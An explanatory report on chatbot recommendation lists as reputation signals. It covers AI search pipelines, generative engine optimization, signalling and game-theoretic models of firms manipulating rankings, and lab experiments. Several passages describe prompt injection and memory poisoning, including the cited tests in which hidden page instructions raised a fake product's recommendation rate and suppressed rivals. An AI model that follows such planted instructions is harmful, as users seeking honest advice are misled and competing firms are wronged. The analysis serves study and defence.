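# AI-Generated Rankings of People and Firms as Manipulable Reputation Signals

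## How a chatbot comes to rank people and firms

People ask chatbots to recommend doctors, lawyers, financial advisers, software and shops, and the chatbot usually replies with a few names. Such a list works as a reputation signal, meaning something observable, like a star rating or a place in a ranking, from which people infer the quality of a person or firm. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Salesforce survey in which 39% of 8,350 shoppers across 21 countries used AI for product discovery and related shopping tasks. The people and firms on these lists, and those missing from them, have an interest in changing them, and those who place well can advertise it as an endorsement.

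Many of the lists come from AI search, in which a chatbot or search engine retrieves web pages and writes one answer from them, usually with citations. ChatGPT's search function, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews work this way.

### From the question to the list

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT, "Who is the best financial adviser in Denver?" The system can answer from model memory, meaning what the language model learned in training, or it can search the web first. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Users can also turn search on themselves.

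Whether a chatbot searches the web affects which people and firms it names. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, sent the same 2,010 questions about doctors, advisory firms and other local providers in large US cities to one commercial model, once with web search off and once with it on. With search off, firms with more than 100 employees made up 55% of the recommended advisory firms that the researchers could match to the official register. With search on, that share fell to 13%, and smaller local firms took their place. Ibrahim and Zaki suspect that, without search, a model is most likely to name the firms people have written most about, though they could not inspect the training data to confirm it. The answer reads just as fluently either way, and users often get no sign that the names were produced without a search. The run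 with search cost $163 and the run without it cost $20, which gives whoever pays for the model a reason to leave search off.

If the system does search, it typically rewrites the question first. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may turn "What are some good restaurants near me?" into "top restaurants San Francisco" after estimating the user's location. It can also draw on saved memories, the notes it keeps about a user, and search for vegan restaurants if the user is vegan. After reading the first results, it may send narrower queries. Google's guide for website owners describes a similar step, called "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related searches at once. In Ibrahim and Zaki's test, the model ran five to seven searches per answer. The Denver question might become "top fee-only financial advisors Denver", which already favours one kind of adviser even though the user never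 mentioned fees.

The next step is retrieval. Google uses its own search index. For business and education accounts, ChatGPT may send its queries to Microsoft's Bing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. Wen and colleagues say a typical retrieval system works in two passes. It first collects a manageable set of candidate pages with a fast method, often keyword matching. A slower pass then compares each page's meaning with the query's, usually by turning both into lists of numbers and measuring how close they are, and keeps the k closest pages.

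A reranker may then reorder the retrieved pages and decide which few the model reads. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the reranker as scoring pages for relevance and credibility. The model reads only the top k pages, so the page ranked k + 1 contributes nothing, however close its score is to that of the page above it. Wen and colleagues point out that a slight change to a page, or to the scoring, can therefore move a firm into or out of the answer.

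Last, the language model reads the selected pages and writes a reply with links. In Ibrahim and Zaki's test, answers averaged 3.2 to 4.5 links, depending on the kind of provider. They caution that citations show only the sources the system reports using, and that a cited page may not be the reason a particular name made the list.

### A new list for every question

The scores produced in these steps apply to web pages, for a single query, and no step uses a table of scores for advisers. The model writes the list as it writes any other text, by drawing each next word from a range of probable ones. Once the answer is finished, there is no underlying ranking for anyone to consult.

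Rand Fishkin of the marketing research company SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a startup that sells AI tracking tools, measured how much the lists vary. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that their volunteers ran 12 requests for recommendations, on topics from headphones to cancer hospitals, 60 to 100 times each on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. ChatGPT and Google each returned the same set of brands less than 1% of the time, and the same set in the same order less than 0.1% of the time. This is a strict standard, since changing a single name makes a list count as different. The volunteers kept their own settings, so location and saved memories may explain some of the variation.

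The lists were far from random, though. When 142 people each wrote their own request for headphones for a travelling relative, hardly any two requests looked alike, yet Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers. So although each list is a single draw, how often a name appears across many answers is fairly stable.

Some of the variation arises before the model starts to write. Wen and colleagues put 30 questions and paraphrases of them to seven OpenAI and Gemini models. On the Gemini models, the cited websites changed for every question after rewording. (Identical questions also produce changing answers, so part of that may have nothing to do with the wording.)

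*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the last step. The researchers invented 80 brands, published six differently worded pages with identical specifications for each brand's product, and gave ChatGPT the six links to rank. When they repeated the request with the links in the same order, ChatGPT kept the same winner for 80% of brands. When they reversed the order, the results shifted. Pages from their most successful rewriting method ranked first for 73.8% of brands when their links were listed last, and for 93.8% when they were listed first. On Gemini, the same reversal changed which rewriting method won most often. Link order, though irrelevant to quality, therefore helps determine which candidate ranks first, even when the candidates and evidence stay the same.

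### Where an interested party can act

The Denver adviser can start with her own website, either by rewriting it or by publishing a self-ranking list, a "best of" list whose author places itself first. A page titled "Best financial advisers in Denver" has an advantage because it closely resembles the query the system is likely to send. To appear in ChatGPT's search answers, the site must allow OpenAI's search crawler, the program that collects pages for search. OpenAI says its systems take about 24 hours to adjust when a site changes its crawling permissions.

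She can also seed other people's sites, which means putting content on sites that AI search uses in order to change its answers about someone. Google confirms that its AI features can show what people say about products and services in blogs, videos and forum discussions. Liu and colleagues tested 22 publishing platforms linked to websites that AI search cites, and 15 had low or medium barriers to both registering and posting. In their experiments, the first citations came between 24 hours and more than five days after publication. After they bought a set of posts from a vendor, one AI search service cited one of the posts within an hour. However, these topics were invented or little contested, while an adviser in a large city competes with many existing pages.

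Another method is prompt injection, which uses text in a page, link or document that a model follows as an instruction when it should treat it as content. This works because the model receives the user's question and the retrieved pages as one stretch of text and has to distinguish commands from content by the words alone. An instruction planted in a page takes effect once AI search picks up the page, which happens within hours or days. Microsoft has reported finding such instructions behind "Summarize with AI" links.

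In stored-memory poisoning, someone gets an assistant to save a promotional instruction among its notes about a user, which biases later answers to that user but not to anyone else. The effect can begin with the next relevant question and lasts until the user finds and deletes the note.

Training data is the slower way to influence a chatbot's answers. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for search and for training, and a website can allow one and block the other. A new page collected for training can influence a model's memory only after the company trains a new version or retrains the old one. The adviser can neither schedule nor verify that training. Any effect will be hard to trace, because an answer from memory has no retrieved source to cite.

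### Generative engine optimization

Website owners have tried to influence search rankings for as long as search engines have existed. Search engine optimization (SEO) is the practice of changing pages, and the links that point to them, so that they rank higher in search results. Much of it is ordinary good publishing. The rest includes tactics listed in Google's spam policies, such as stuffing pages with repeated keywords, putting white text on a white background, buying links, and generating pages in bulk to attract search traffic.

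Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, gave the new version its name. They worried that AI answers would take visitors away from websites and leave owners with little control over how their work appeared, and they presented generative engine optimization as a remedy, particularly for small businesses and individual creators. Formally, they treat an AI search system as a function that takes a question q and personal information P about the user, and returns an answer r. The owner of a page c wants to maximize its visibility in r, and the simplest measure of that is a share of words:

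visibility of c in r = (words in sentences that cite c) / (words in r)

If 60 of an answer's 200 words are in sentences that cite the adviser's page, her visibility is 0.3. The measure divides the words of a sentence with several citations equally among the sources, and a second version gives less weight to sentences further down the answer. Aggarwal and colleagues tried nine ways of rewriting a page, including a more authoritative tone, simpler language, and added quotations or statistics, and reported visibility gains of up to 40%.

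This measures how much of an answer is based on a page, but not whether the answer recommends anybody. A sentence that warns readers off a firm can cite the firm's own website. The term GEO has since widened to cover changing or publishing any content so that AI search mentions, cites or recommends its subject more often. Wen and colleagues find that commercial providers such as Profound and AirOps produce content for the client's own site and for outside platforms, then track how often the client appears in live answers.

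Academic work has mostly tested the effect of rewriting a page that the model has already been given. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, object that in practice the page must first get through retrieval and reranking. Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, accept that for shopping assistants, too, rewriting a product description can improve the product's rank only if the product is among the retrieved candidates.

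Google disputes that GEO is separate from SEO. Its AI features rely on its core search ranking, so it recommends ordinary SEO in its guide. It says site owners don't need to create special files for AI systems, split text into small pieces, or rewrite content just for AI. It also says that seeking inauthentic "mentions" across the web "isn't as helpful as it might seem". The guide includes no measurements to support this advice, and it covers only Google's own products.

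### Optimization or manipulation

The adviser might move her fees and qualifications out of a brochure and into plain text on her website. This presents true facts more clearly, and hardly anyone objects to it. She might pay a blogger to call her the best in Denver and keep the payment quiet, or publish a list that ranks herself but looks like independent journalism. Both are undisclosed self-promotion, though every checkable fact in them may be true. Inventing client testimonials or investment returns is fabrication. A hidden instruction to recommend her differs from all of these because it gives the model no information about her.

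*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of GEO, proposes four tests that legitimate optimization must pass. The facts and their qualifications must remain true. Readers must be able to verify the statistics, reviews and references. The document must inform the user and contain no hidden commands to the model. It must also disclose its commercial intent and not disparage competitors with made-up claims. Kim and colleagues distinguish more coarsely between "black-hat" injection of malicious content and "white-hat" cooperative editing, and the paid blogger fits neither category very well.

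People disagree about where honest optimization ends, partly because honest and dishonest optimizers both want more visibility. Wen and colleagues observe that the two differ only in the limits they accept. An optimizer can also end up making unsupported claims without deciding to lie. Aggarwal and colleagues classed adding statistics as a method that improves presentation without requiring extra content. When Kong and colleagues applied the method to their 80 invented brands, an automated check flagged unsupported numbers in all 80 descriptions, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". Under the method's instructions, the rewriting model should add compelling statistics and may use hypothetical ones.

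The disagreement about truthful rewriting is harder to resolve. Bagga and colleagues asked the ranking model to flag descriptions that looked misleading or manipulative, and concluded that under this simple defence the gains from GEO reflect real improvement in content. A description that answers a buyer's question may well serve her better, but it does not improve the product. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, wording alone determined the winners among products with the same specifications. A model that checks for suspicious prose also cannot detect a payment that the prose does not mention. Wen and colleagues argue that commercial optimization often works through accurate content that breaks no rule, so better filtering would not reveal the commercial tie.

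Google's spam policies cover attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Search. This wording dates from 15 May 2026 and, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), added no new rules. Separate pages for every way of phrasing a question violate the policy if the owner made them primarily to manipulate rankings or AI answers. Judging pages by purpose is sensible but difficult, since two advisers could publish nearly identical text for different reasons.

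### Older reputation signals

The ways people judged financial advisers before chatbots all have faults. Businesses often fake customer reviews, and Ibrahim and Zaki note that experts contest even official quality ratings. But these older signals give a doubtful reader something to examine.

| Signal | Who vouches for it | Stated criteria | Checking and appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star rating | Customers, through a review platform | Average of the customers' scores | Anyone can read the reviews and see how many there are; a business can dispute a review with the platform |
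| Editorial ranking | A named publisher | The publisher's test or judging method, if it discloses one | Readers can return to the same list; a firm can complain to the publisher |
| Official register | A public authority | Legally defined records | Anyone can look up an entry; a firm can seek correction of an error |
| Chatbot's list | Nobody in particular | Usually none | Users can open the cited pages but cannot see the rejected candidates; a person left out has no decision to appeal |

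The Australian consumer group CHOICE points out in *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* that it tests products in its own accredited laboratory and stands by the results. The US Securities and Exchange Commission keeps a register of 17,155 investment advisory firms that shows whether a firm has disclosed criminal, regulatory or civil events. The register does not identify the best firm, and a large part of a chatbot's appeal is that it will name one.

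OpenAI says only that ChatGPT ranks search results by "multiple factors" meant to surface relevant and reliable information, and warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong. An official register can make a chatbot's answer more authoritative if the chatbot happens to retrieve it. In Ibrahim and Zaki's test, 20.7% of the citations for advisory firms led to government websites, compared with 0.3% for doctors, where the answers relied on health systems' marketing and appointment-booking pages. A user who sees only the names cannot tell which kind of source the chatbot used.

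Wen and colleagues define contestability as the ability of affected people to understand and challenge how a system selects its recommendations. Citations help a little by showing some of what the model read, but they don't show what the system passed over. If the user asks why a firm made the list, the same opaque system writes the explanation. A website owner whose pages Google penalizes for trading on a host site's reputation can request reconsideration, but an adviser whom a chatbot doesn't mention has no comparable procedure.

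A client also can't check an adviser's claim that a chatbot ranked her first, because asking again produces another list. If the adviser appears in one answer out of five and the answers vary independently, asking twenty times gives her a 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%, chance of appearing in at least one list. She can publish a screenshot of that list, and a competitor with the same odds can produce one that is just as genuine.

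## Theory: what a ranking is worth when those ranked can influence it

The Denver adviser's screenshot should raise a client's opinion of the adviser only to the extent that the chatbot names excellent advisers more often than ordinary ones. If it names both equally often, even a genuine screenshot gives her no reason to think better of the adviser.

### How optimization dilutes a list

Suppose one firm in ten is excellent, and an AI search system that nobody tries to influence names each excellent firm with probability 0.5 and each other firm with probability 0.05. Out of 1,000 firms, it names on average 50 of the 100 excellent ones and 45 of the other 900. A named firm is therefore excellent with probability 50/95, or about 0.53, compared with 0.10 for a firm picked at random.

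Now suppose 30% of the other firms optimize, and the system names these 270 firms at the same rate as excellent ones. The list then contains 135 optimizers, about 32 ordinary firms that did not optimize, and the same 50 excellent firms. The probability that a named firm is excellent falls to about 0.23, but a client who doesn't know about the optimization will still assume it is 0.53.

Bayes' rule gives the general form:

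P(excellent, given named) = πe / (πe + (1 − π)o)

Here π is the share of firms that are excellent, e is the rate at which the system names excellent firms, and o is its average rate for ordinary firms. For a given π, how informative the list is depends only on the ratio e/o. Optimization raised o from 0.05 to 0.185, so the ratio fell from 10 to 2.7. If every ordinary firm optimized, the ratio would be 1, and the list would be no better than a random draw.

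The example simplifies by assuming that quality comes in only two grades, that excellent firms never optimize, and that the list can grow from 95 names to more than 216. Real lists have only a few places. If the list stayed at 95 names and every firm's chances shrank in proportion, the probability that a named firm is excellent would still be 0.23. But an excellent firm's chance of being named would fall from 0.5 to about 0.22, so the excellent firms, and not just the clients, would be worse off.

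### When a signal that firms can buy is still informative

A signal can still be useful when those it describes can influence it. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied employers who cannot observe applicants' productivity before hiring them. He distinguished "indices", which an applicant cannot alter, from "signals", which she can alter by spending money, time or effort. A place on a chatbot's list is a signal in Spence's sense once firms can influence the list, though it looks like an index because the chatbot seems to choose independently.

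Spence's central condition is that the signal must cost less for more capable people. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and pays y for y units of education, while the other is worth 2 and pays y/2. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers don't buy the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive ones do if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. Education then separates the groups perfectly, even though it makes nobody more productive in this example. If education cost y for everybody, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

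Excellent advisory firms can probably win a place at a lower signalling cost than mediocre ones where AI search relies on real client reviews or independent press coverage, which satisfied clients help to produce. Automated rewriting costs about the same for everyone, so it gives excellent firms little advantage. Fabrication may even favour unscrupulous advisers, since scrupulous ones find it harder to invent testimonials, and Spence counts such psychic costs as signalling costs.

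Spence also assumes that employers eventually learn how productive their workers are and revise the wages they offer, so that mistaken beliefs don't last. That correction is weak for chatbot rankings, because a client may need years to find out whether her adviser was any good, and what she learns reaches the chatbot only if she writes it in a source the chatbot uses.

Signalling can be expensive even when it reveals quality. In *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Frankel and Kartik calculate that signalling consumes a share B/(B + S) of the surplus in a broad class of models where better types send visibly stronger signals. B measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived quality, and S measures how quickly the cost advantage grows with true quality. As S approaches zero, the share approaches 1. If excellent advisers have only a slight cost advantage in GEO, they can distinguish themselves only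 by spending nearly everything they stand to gain.

### Goodhart's law

"When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," in Strathern's popular 1997 wording. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), the economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in 1975, after several central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and the measures' relationship with inflation had broken down.

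We can't tell from the slogan version of Goodhart's law how bad the damage will be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often extreme gaps occur between the measure and the goal. When extreme gaps are very rare (a "light tail"), a top score still mostly reflects the goal, but when they are fairly common (a "heavy tail"), most top scorers have a huge gap. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal and find that the nature of the effect stays the same when both have light tails.

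A chatbot names only a few of many candidates, so extremes matter a great deal. Rewriting that gives many pages a modest lift is closer to the light-tailed case, while a hidden instruction that puts a page first regardless of its quality is closer to the heavy-tailed one. Which case describes real lists is an empirical question. In the worked example, the diluted list still beats a random pick, at 0.23 against 0.10. It would do worse than a random pick if more than 60% of the ordinary firms optimized and the system named those firms with probability 0.8.

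The damage can also grow without any change in the software. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model people who differ in what they would naturally do and how easily they can game a measure. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural trait. Showing the actions to additional observers can therefore leave existing observers less well informed. If that holds here, a chatbot's list becomes less informative as more clients rely on it, and a firm's ability to advertise its placing makes the problem worse.

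Evidence from school testing shows that gaming need not make a measure less informative. *Stakes and Signals* examines a natural experiment in Brazil in which similar students took the same test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for top universities. The score gap between rich and poor students widened when the stakes were high, which is consistent with wealthy families paying for preparation. Yet the scores became more informative about how students did at university. The ability to game a test can be related to what people want to learn from it. It is much less clear whether an adviser's skill at generative engine optimization (GEO) is related to her skill at managing money.

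### When optimization improves the list

An unmanipulated list can also be bad. Suppose the system misses half of the excellent firms because they are obscure and have published little. If all the excellent firms now describe themselves properly, and the system names each with probability 0.9, the probability that a named firm is excellent rises from 0.53 to 0.67.

That gain lasts only if few ordinary firms optimize too. Optimization helps when it raises e by a larger factor than o, and here e has risen by a factor of 1.8. If about 9% of ordinary firms optimize with the success assumed earlier, o rises by the same factor and the gain disappears. Because o starts so low, even a little success among ordinary firms raises it by a large factor. If 30% of them optimize, the figure would reach only 0.38 even if the system named every excellent firm.

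*The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing* finds a similar condition for search engines. In its model, without paid links, optimization improves the ranking if and only if a site's quality has a sufficiently positive correlation with how much the site values attracting consumers. An earlier version, *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Rankings*, explains that optimization can then correct the search engine's measurement errors, though wasteful spending may leave the sites worse off. The condition might hold for a restaurant that profits from returning customers, but it looks doubtful for financial advice, where the adviser who charges the highest fees may gain the most from each new client.

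### The optimizers' dilemma

Whether firms optimize depends partly on what their rivals do. For example, two equally good advisers might compete for new business worth $100,000 a year. An optimization campaign costs $10,000 and has a 60% chance of success. If neither adviser runs a successful campaign, they split the business equally. If only one does, she wins all of it. If both do, they split only $50,000, because the AI's answers have become less useful and clients trust them less.

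An adviser who optimizes alone expects 0.6 × $100,000 + 0.4 × $50,000 − $10,000 = $70,000. Her rival expects 0.4 × $50,000 = $20,000. The table gives expected payoffs in thousands of dollars, with adviser A's first.

| | B holds back | B optimizes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| A optimizes | 70, 20 | 31, 31 |

A earns more by optimizing, whether B holds back (70 instead of 50) or optimizes too (31 instead of 20). The same is true of B, so both optimize and each gets 31, although each would get 50 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it doesn't depend on clients losing trust. Even if the market kept its full value, each adviser would get only 40 if both optimized, because their campaigns would cancel out and both would still have to pay for them. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr,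 2025) reports a version of this dilemma on working systems.

Cost matters a lot here. At more than $30,000, a campaign wouldn't pay even against a rival who held back.

### When restraint holds

The table describes a single round. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) analyses the same dilemma repeated indefinitely, so each firm can punish the other. The numbers above are one case of Hu's model, with a market of size 1, an attack cost of c = 0.1 and a probability of p = 0.6 that an attack succeeds. When both attacks succeed, a fraction β = 0.5 of the market's value remains.

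Firms also differ in patience. The discount factor δ is what a dollar in the next round is worth today, so a firm with δ = 0.9 values it at 90 cents. Suppose each firm holds back until the other attacks, and from then on attacks forever. Hu shows that restraint is rational if and only if

δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

The numerator reflects the immediate gain from attacking first, and the denominator reflects how much more the attacker earns in that round than in one where both attack. For the two advisers the threshold is 0.51. An established firm that discounts next year's income by 10% has a discount factor of 0.9, well above the threshold, so on these numbers the model predicts restraint.

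Restraint requires more patience when punishment is milder. If the rival retaliates for one round and then forgives, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 2c/p, or 0.67 here. Reusable tools also make restraint harder to sustain. If the $10,000 is a one-off investment, the threshold under permanent punishment rises from 0.51 to 0.69. Cheaper campaigns have a larger effect, and at $100 per campaign the thresholds are 0.77 with permanent punishment and 0.997 with one-round retaliation. Hu cites computing costs of about $15 to $450 in earlier experiments on ranking manipulation, though attacking a real market may cost more.

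In Hu's model, a defence that makes attacks less likely to succeed can lead firms that would otherwise hold back to attack. Take δ = 0.7, β = 0.5 and a campaign that costs $1,000. If attacks succeed 90% of the time, the threshold for δ is 0.67 and the firms hold back. A defence that halves the success rate to 45% raises the threshold to 0.78, and they attack. The gain from a lone attack falls in proportion to the success rate p, but the damage from mutual attack falls with p², so the defence weakens the deterrent faster than the temptation. If attackers can choose the strength of their attacks, they do best in this example at a success rate of about 43%, so capping the rate at 60% has no effect. The cap would have to fall to about 7% before holding back became the better choice.

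This is a reason to make attacks more expensive as well as more likely to fail, as Hu advises. It is a weak reason to leave a system undefended, because the deterrent at 90% exists only if firms can see each other attack and expect permanent retaliation. Hu assumes they can see attacks and calls this the best case for cooperation. In practice, the Denver adviser may notice that a rival has risen in the answers, but she can't tell whether the rival paid a blogger, improved their own website or got lucky.

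Firms also differ in how tempted they are to attack. In Hu's model, restraint fails if the firm with the lowest attack costs, the best chance of success or the least patience would rather attack. A business that expects to close within a year, for example, has little to lose by attacking.

Restraint is even harder to sustain in a larger market. With ten equal advisers and the original costs, each earns $10,000 by holding back, while a lone optimizer expects $54,000. One round of retaliation can take away at most the $10,000, so it cannot deter her. Hu argues that once many firms attack, additional attackers make restraint easier to sustain, because more winners share the prize. But the many-player formula is unreliable, because when applied to two firms, it counts every case with a single successful attacker as a win for the same firm, which contradicts the two-player model.

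### The platform's response

An AI search platform can respond to manipulation. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) models a repeated contest in which suppliers rewrite their pages after seeing the platform's current defence, and the platform then adjusts. The platform sees the pages before and after rewriting but not the strategy behind the changes. Each page's score rises with its quality and falls with a penalty for manipulation.

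They show that, for small changes, the platform's best penalty weakens as quality and manipulation become more correlated, and drops to zero above a certain correlation. If excellent advisers write in the same promotional style as everyone else, penalizing that style also removes excellent advisers from the answers. The optimizers' dilemma undermines this defence because it pushes good firms to optimize too, which makes optimization a poorer guide to which pages to distrust.

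Xu and colleagues propose that the platform also reward rewrites that bring out checkable facts. In Spence's terms, this gives firms with real substance a cheaper way to be noticed. But their method checks facts against the supplier's original page, so a false claim already on that page could still earn credit.

How a platform divides credit among publishers affects whether the contest settles. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) represents pages and answers as points in space. Publishers move their pages to win citations, but are penalized for straying from their original content. If all the credit goes to the page closest to the answer, some of these games have no equilibrium, meaning that at least one publisher can always gain by revising her page. In the paper's simulations, spreading credit more smoothly usually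 led to a settled outcome, but settled outcomes weren't always better for users or publishers. The paper measures users' welfare by the relevance of answers and citations, so it wouldn't capture the harm from a highly relevant recommendation of a bad adviser.

### Information cascades

In the models so far, clients read the list and firms try to influence it. Clients also watch one another, so an early error can spread even if nobody intends it to. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example with two neighbouring restaurants. Before anyone has private information, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. A hundred people arrive one after another, each with an equally reliable hint, and 99 of the hints favour B. The one person whose hint favours A arrives first and goes in. The second person infers that the first had a hint for A. This cancels her own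 hint for B, so she follows the initial odds and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her hint, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 end up at A, although their combined information makes it practically certain that B is better.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes informational cascades, in which people rationally copy their predecessors whatever their own information suggests. In the paper's simplest model, each person receives a private signal about whether something is worth adopting. If the signals are right 70% of the time, a long line of people has about a 25% chance of settling on the wrong choice. Pooling everyone's signals would make an error very unlikely.

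Two extensions apply to chatbots. First, a summary of individual choices, such as total sales, is enough to start a cascade. Second, if the first person to decide is even slightly better informed than everyone else, all the others follow. Clients who believe that a chatbot knows slightly more than they do may sensibly take its first recommendation, and their private knowledge, perhaps of a friend's bad experience with the adviser, then never influences anyone else. Bikhchandani and colleagues infer that someone who wants to change behaviour should concentrate on persuading early leaders. A firm that can influence the chatbot can use it as an early leader that very many people consult.

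Cascades of this kind are fragile because everyone knows that the people who joined later added no information, however many of them there are. Even a public report less informative than one person's private signal can make people reconsider.

### When an endorsement becomes a source

That fragility may not carry over to AI search. Suppose the adviser advertises on her website that a chatbot ranked her first in Denver. A local blog repeats the claim, and two directories copy the blog. The next time someone asks, the system retrieves all four pages. They all derive from one earlier answer, but a system that treats each page as independent will count them as four pieces of evidence. Later followers in the cascade model don't add to anyone's confidence, but here each copy would, and a single critical page would be outnumbered.

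A simple calculation shows what determines the strength of this loop. Let x be the share of answers that name the adviser this month, and suppose next month's share is

next x = a + bx

where a reflects independent evidence and b is the strength of the feedback from published endorsements. If b is below 1, her share settles at a/(1 − b). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, this is 0.2, twice what the independent evidence would give her. A one-month campaign that adds 20 percentage points leaves 10 points a month later and 5 the month after. With b = 0.9, more than half of the boost remains after six months. If b reaches 1, it never fades, at least until x approaches its ceiling of 100%. The adviser can also raise a itself by seeding, and the loop multiplies that too.

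The value of b depends on how often firms publish their placings, whether AI search retrieves those pages, and whether it recognizes copies. An experimenter could estimate b by publishing an endorsement of an invented firm and comparing the AI search answers before and after.

### Which numbers matter most

All the probabilities in the worked example are assumptions, but some need to be measured more carefully than others. The table changes one probability at a time, starting from the case in which 30% of ordinary firms optimize.

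| Change | Chance that a named firm is excellent |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 0.23 |
| The system names ordinary firms that don't optimize with probability 0.02 instead of 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 15% of ordinary firms optimize instead of 30% | 0.32 |
| The system names optimizers with probability 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Excellent firms optimize too, and the system names them with probability 0.9 | 0.35 |
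| One firm in five is excellent instead of one in ten | 0.40 |

The ranking barely improves if the system gets much better at rejecting ordinary firms that don't optimize, because about four in five of the firms it wrongly accepts are now optimizers. It is therefore most useful to measure how many ordinary firms optimize and how often they succeed. Experiments can measure how often they succeed by changing a firm's page without changing its product. Finding out how many firms optimize is harder, because firms that buy undisclosed praise have no reason to report it.

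The example also needs a measure of excellence that doesn't come from the web pages suspected of manipulation. Neither star ratings nor the official register of advisers provides one.

For the dilemma, we don't know what a campaign costs firms, whether they can detect a rival's campaign, or how much business they lose when answers get worse. They may lose almost none if clients don't notice the decline. In Hu's model, β would then be close to 1, and if campaigns were also nearly free, no realistic amount of patience would sustain restraint.

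## Laboratory experiments: what moves a model's choice among given candidates

Most laboratory experiments that measure how often optimization succeeds use the same design. Researchers give the model a user's question and a fixed set of candidates, such as five web pages or ten product listings. They record which candidates the model favours, change the text of one candidate, and ask again. For the Denver adviser, this would mean giving a model the same ten advisers' websites twice, with only hers rewritten the second time. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes this as the standard way to compare GEO methods, since it separates the effect of the text from changes in what a search returns. Because answers vary, researchers average over hundreds or thousands of trials.

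The size of an effect depends on how they measure it. Aggarwal and colleagues mainly use the version of their visibility measure that gives less weight to later sentences:

weighted visibility of c in r = Σ (words in s × e^(−position of s / number of sentences)) / (words in r)

The sum covers every sentence s that cites page c. The first sentence of an answer counts for almost its full length, and the last counts for about 37% of its length. The reported result is the relative change, (new − old) / old, so a page that goes from 2% of an answer to 4% has gained 100%.

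Product experiments more often record positions in a ranked list:

mean rank improvement = average of (position before − position after)

success rate at k = share of trials in which the target finishes in the top k

When researchers vary an attribute such as a star rating, they compare the chance of being chosen at each level, in percentage points.

### Early experiments

For each question in their test, Aggarwal and colleagues took Google's top five results and had GPT-3.5 write an answer from them. They then picked one of the five pages at random and rewrote it in nine different ways. With five sources, the average page accounts for about a fifth of the answer.

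| Rewriting | Weighted share of the answer | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.3% | |
| Added quotations | 27.2% | +41% |
| Added statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| More fluent prose | 24.7% | +28% |
| Added references | 24.6% | +27% |
| Technical terms | 22.7% | +18% |
| Simpler language | 22.0% | +14% |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3% | +10% |
| Unusual words | 20.5% | +6% |
| Repeated keywords | 17.7% | −8% |

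The often-repeated 40% gain comes from the best of these nine methods and amounts to about eight percentage points of an answer. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* rejects it as a general claim about GEO for that reason. The pattern partly held on Perplexity, where quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1% and repeated keywords lowered it to 21.9%.

The measure does not account for whether a page's claims are true. In one example from Aggarwal and colleagues, the rewriting model took a passage that contained no figures and added a claim that the use of robots had risen by 70%, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

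Nestaas and colleagues tested hidden instructions on working search engines. They published 50 pages on their own laboratory's website, many advertising products that don't exist, and asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to compare these products with real ones. On Bing, adding an instruction to a fictitious camera's page raised the camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%. The rate for real cameras from established brands stayed at 57.9%, since Bing could recommend several products at once.

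The same method can hurt a rival. In a test with two fictitious cameras, Bing recommended both every time until one camera's page included an instruction. It then recommended the other camera less often.

An instruction can also influence a model's choice from a third party's page. The researchers invented a newspaper and planted instructions on a separate page to promote it and suppress its competitors. On Bing this succeeded at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for instructions on the promoted page itself. But in 80% of the successes, Bing's answer didn't mention the page that contained the instructions. A firm that gained from such a page could plausibly deny involvement.

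Some of the attacks contained no command. Addressing the assistant and praising the product was sometimes enough, so a filter that removes commands would not have stopped every attack.

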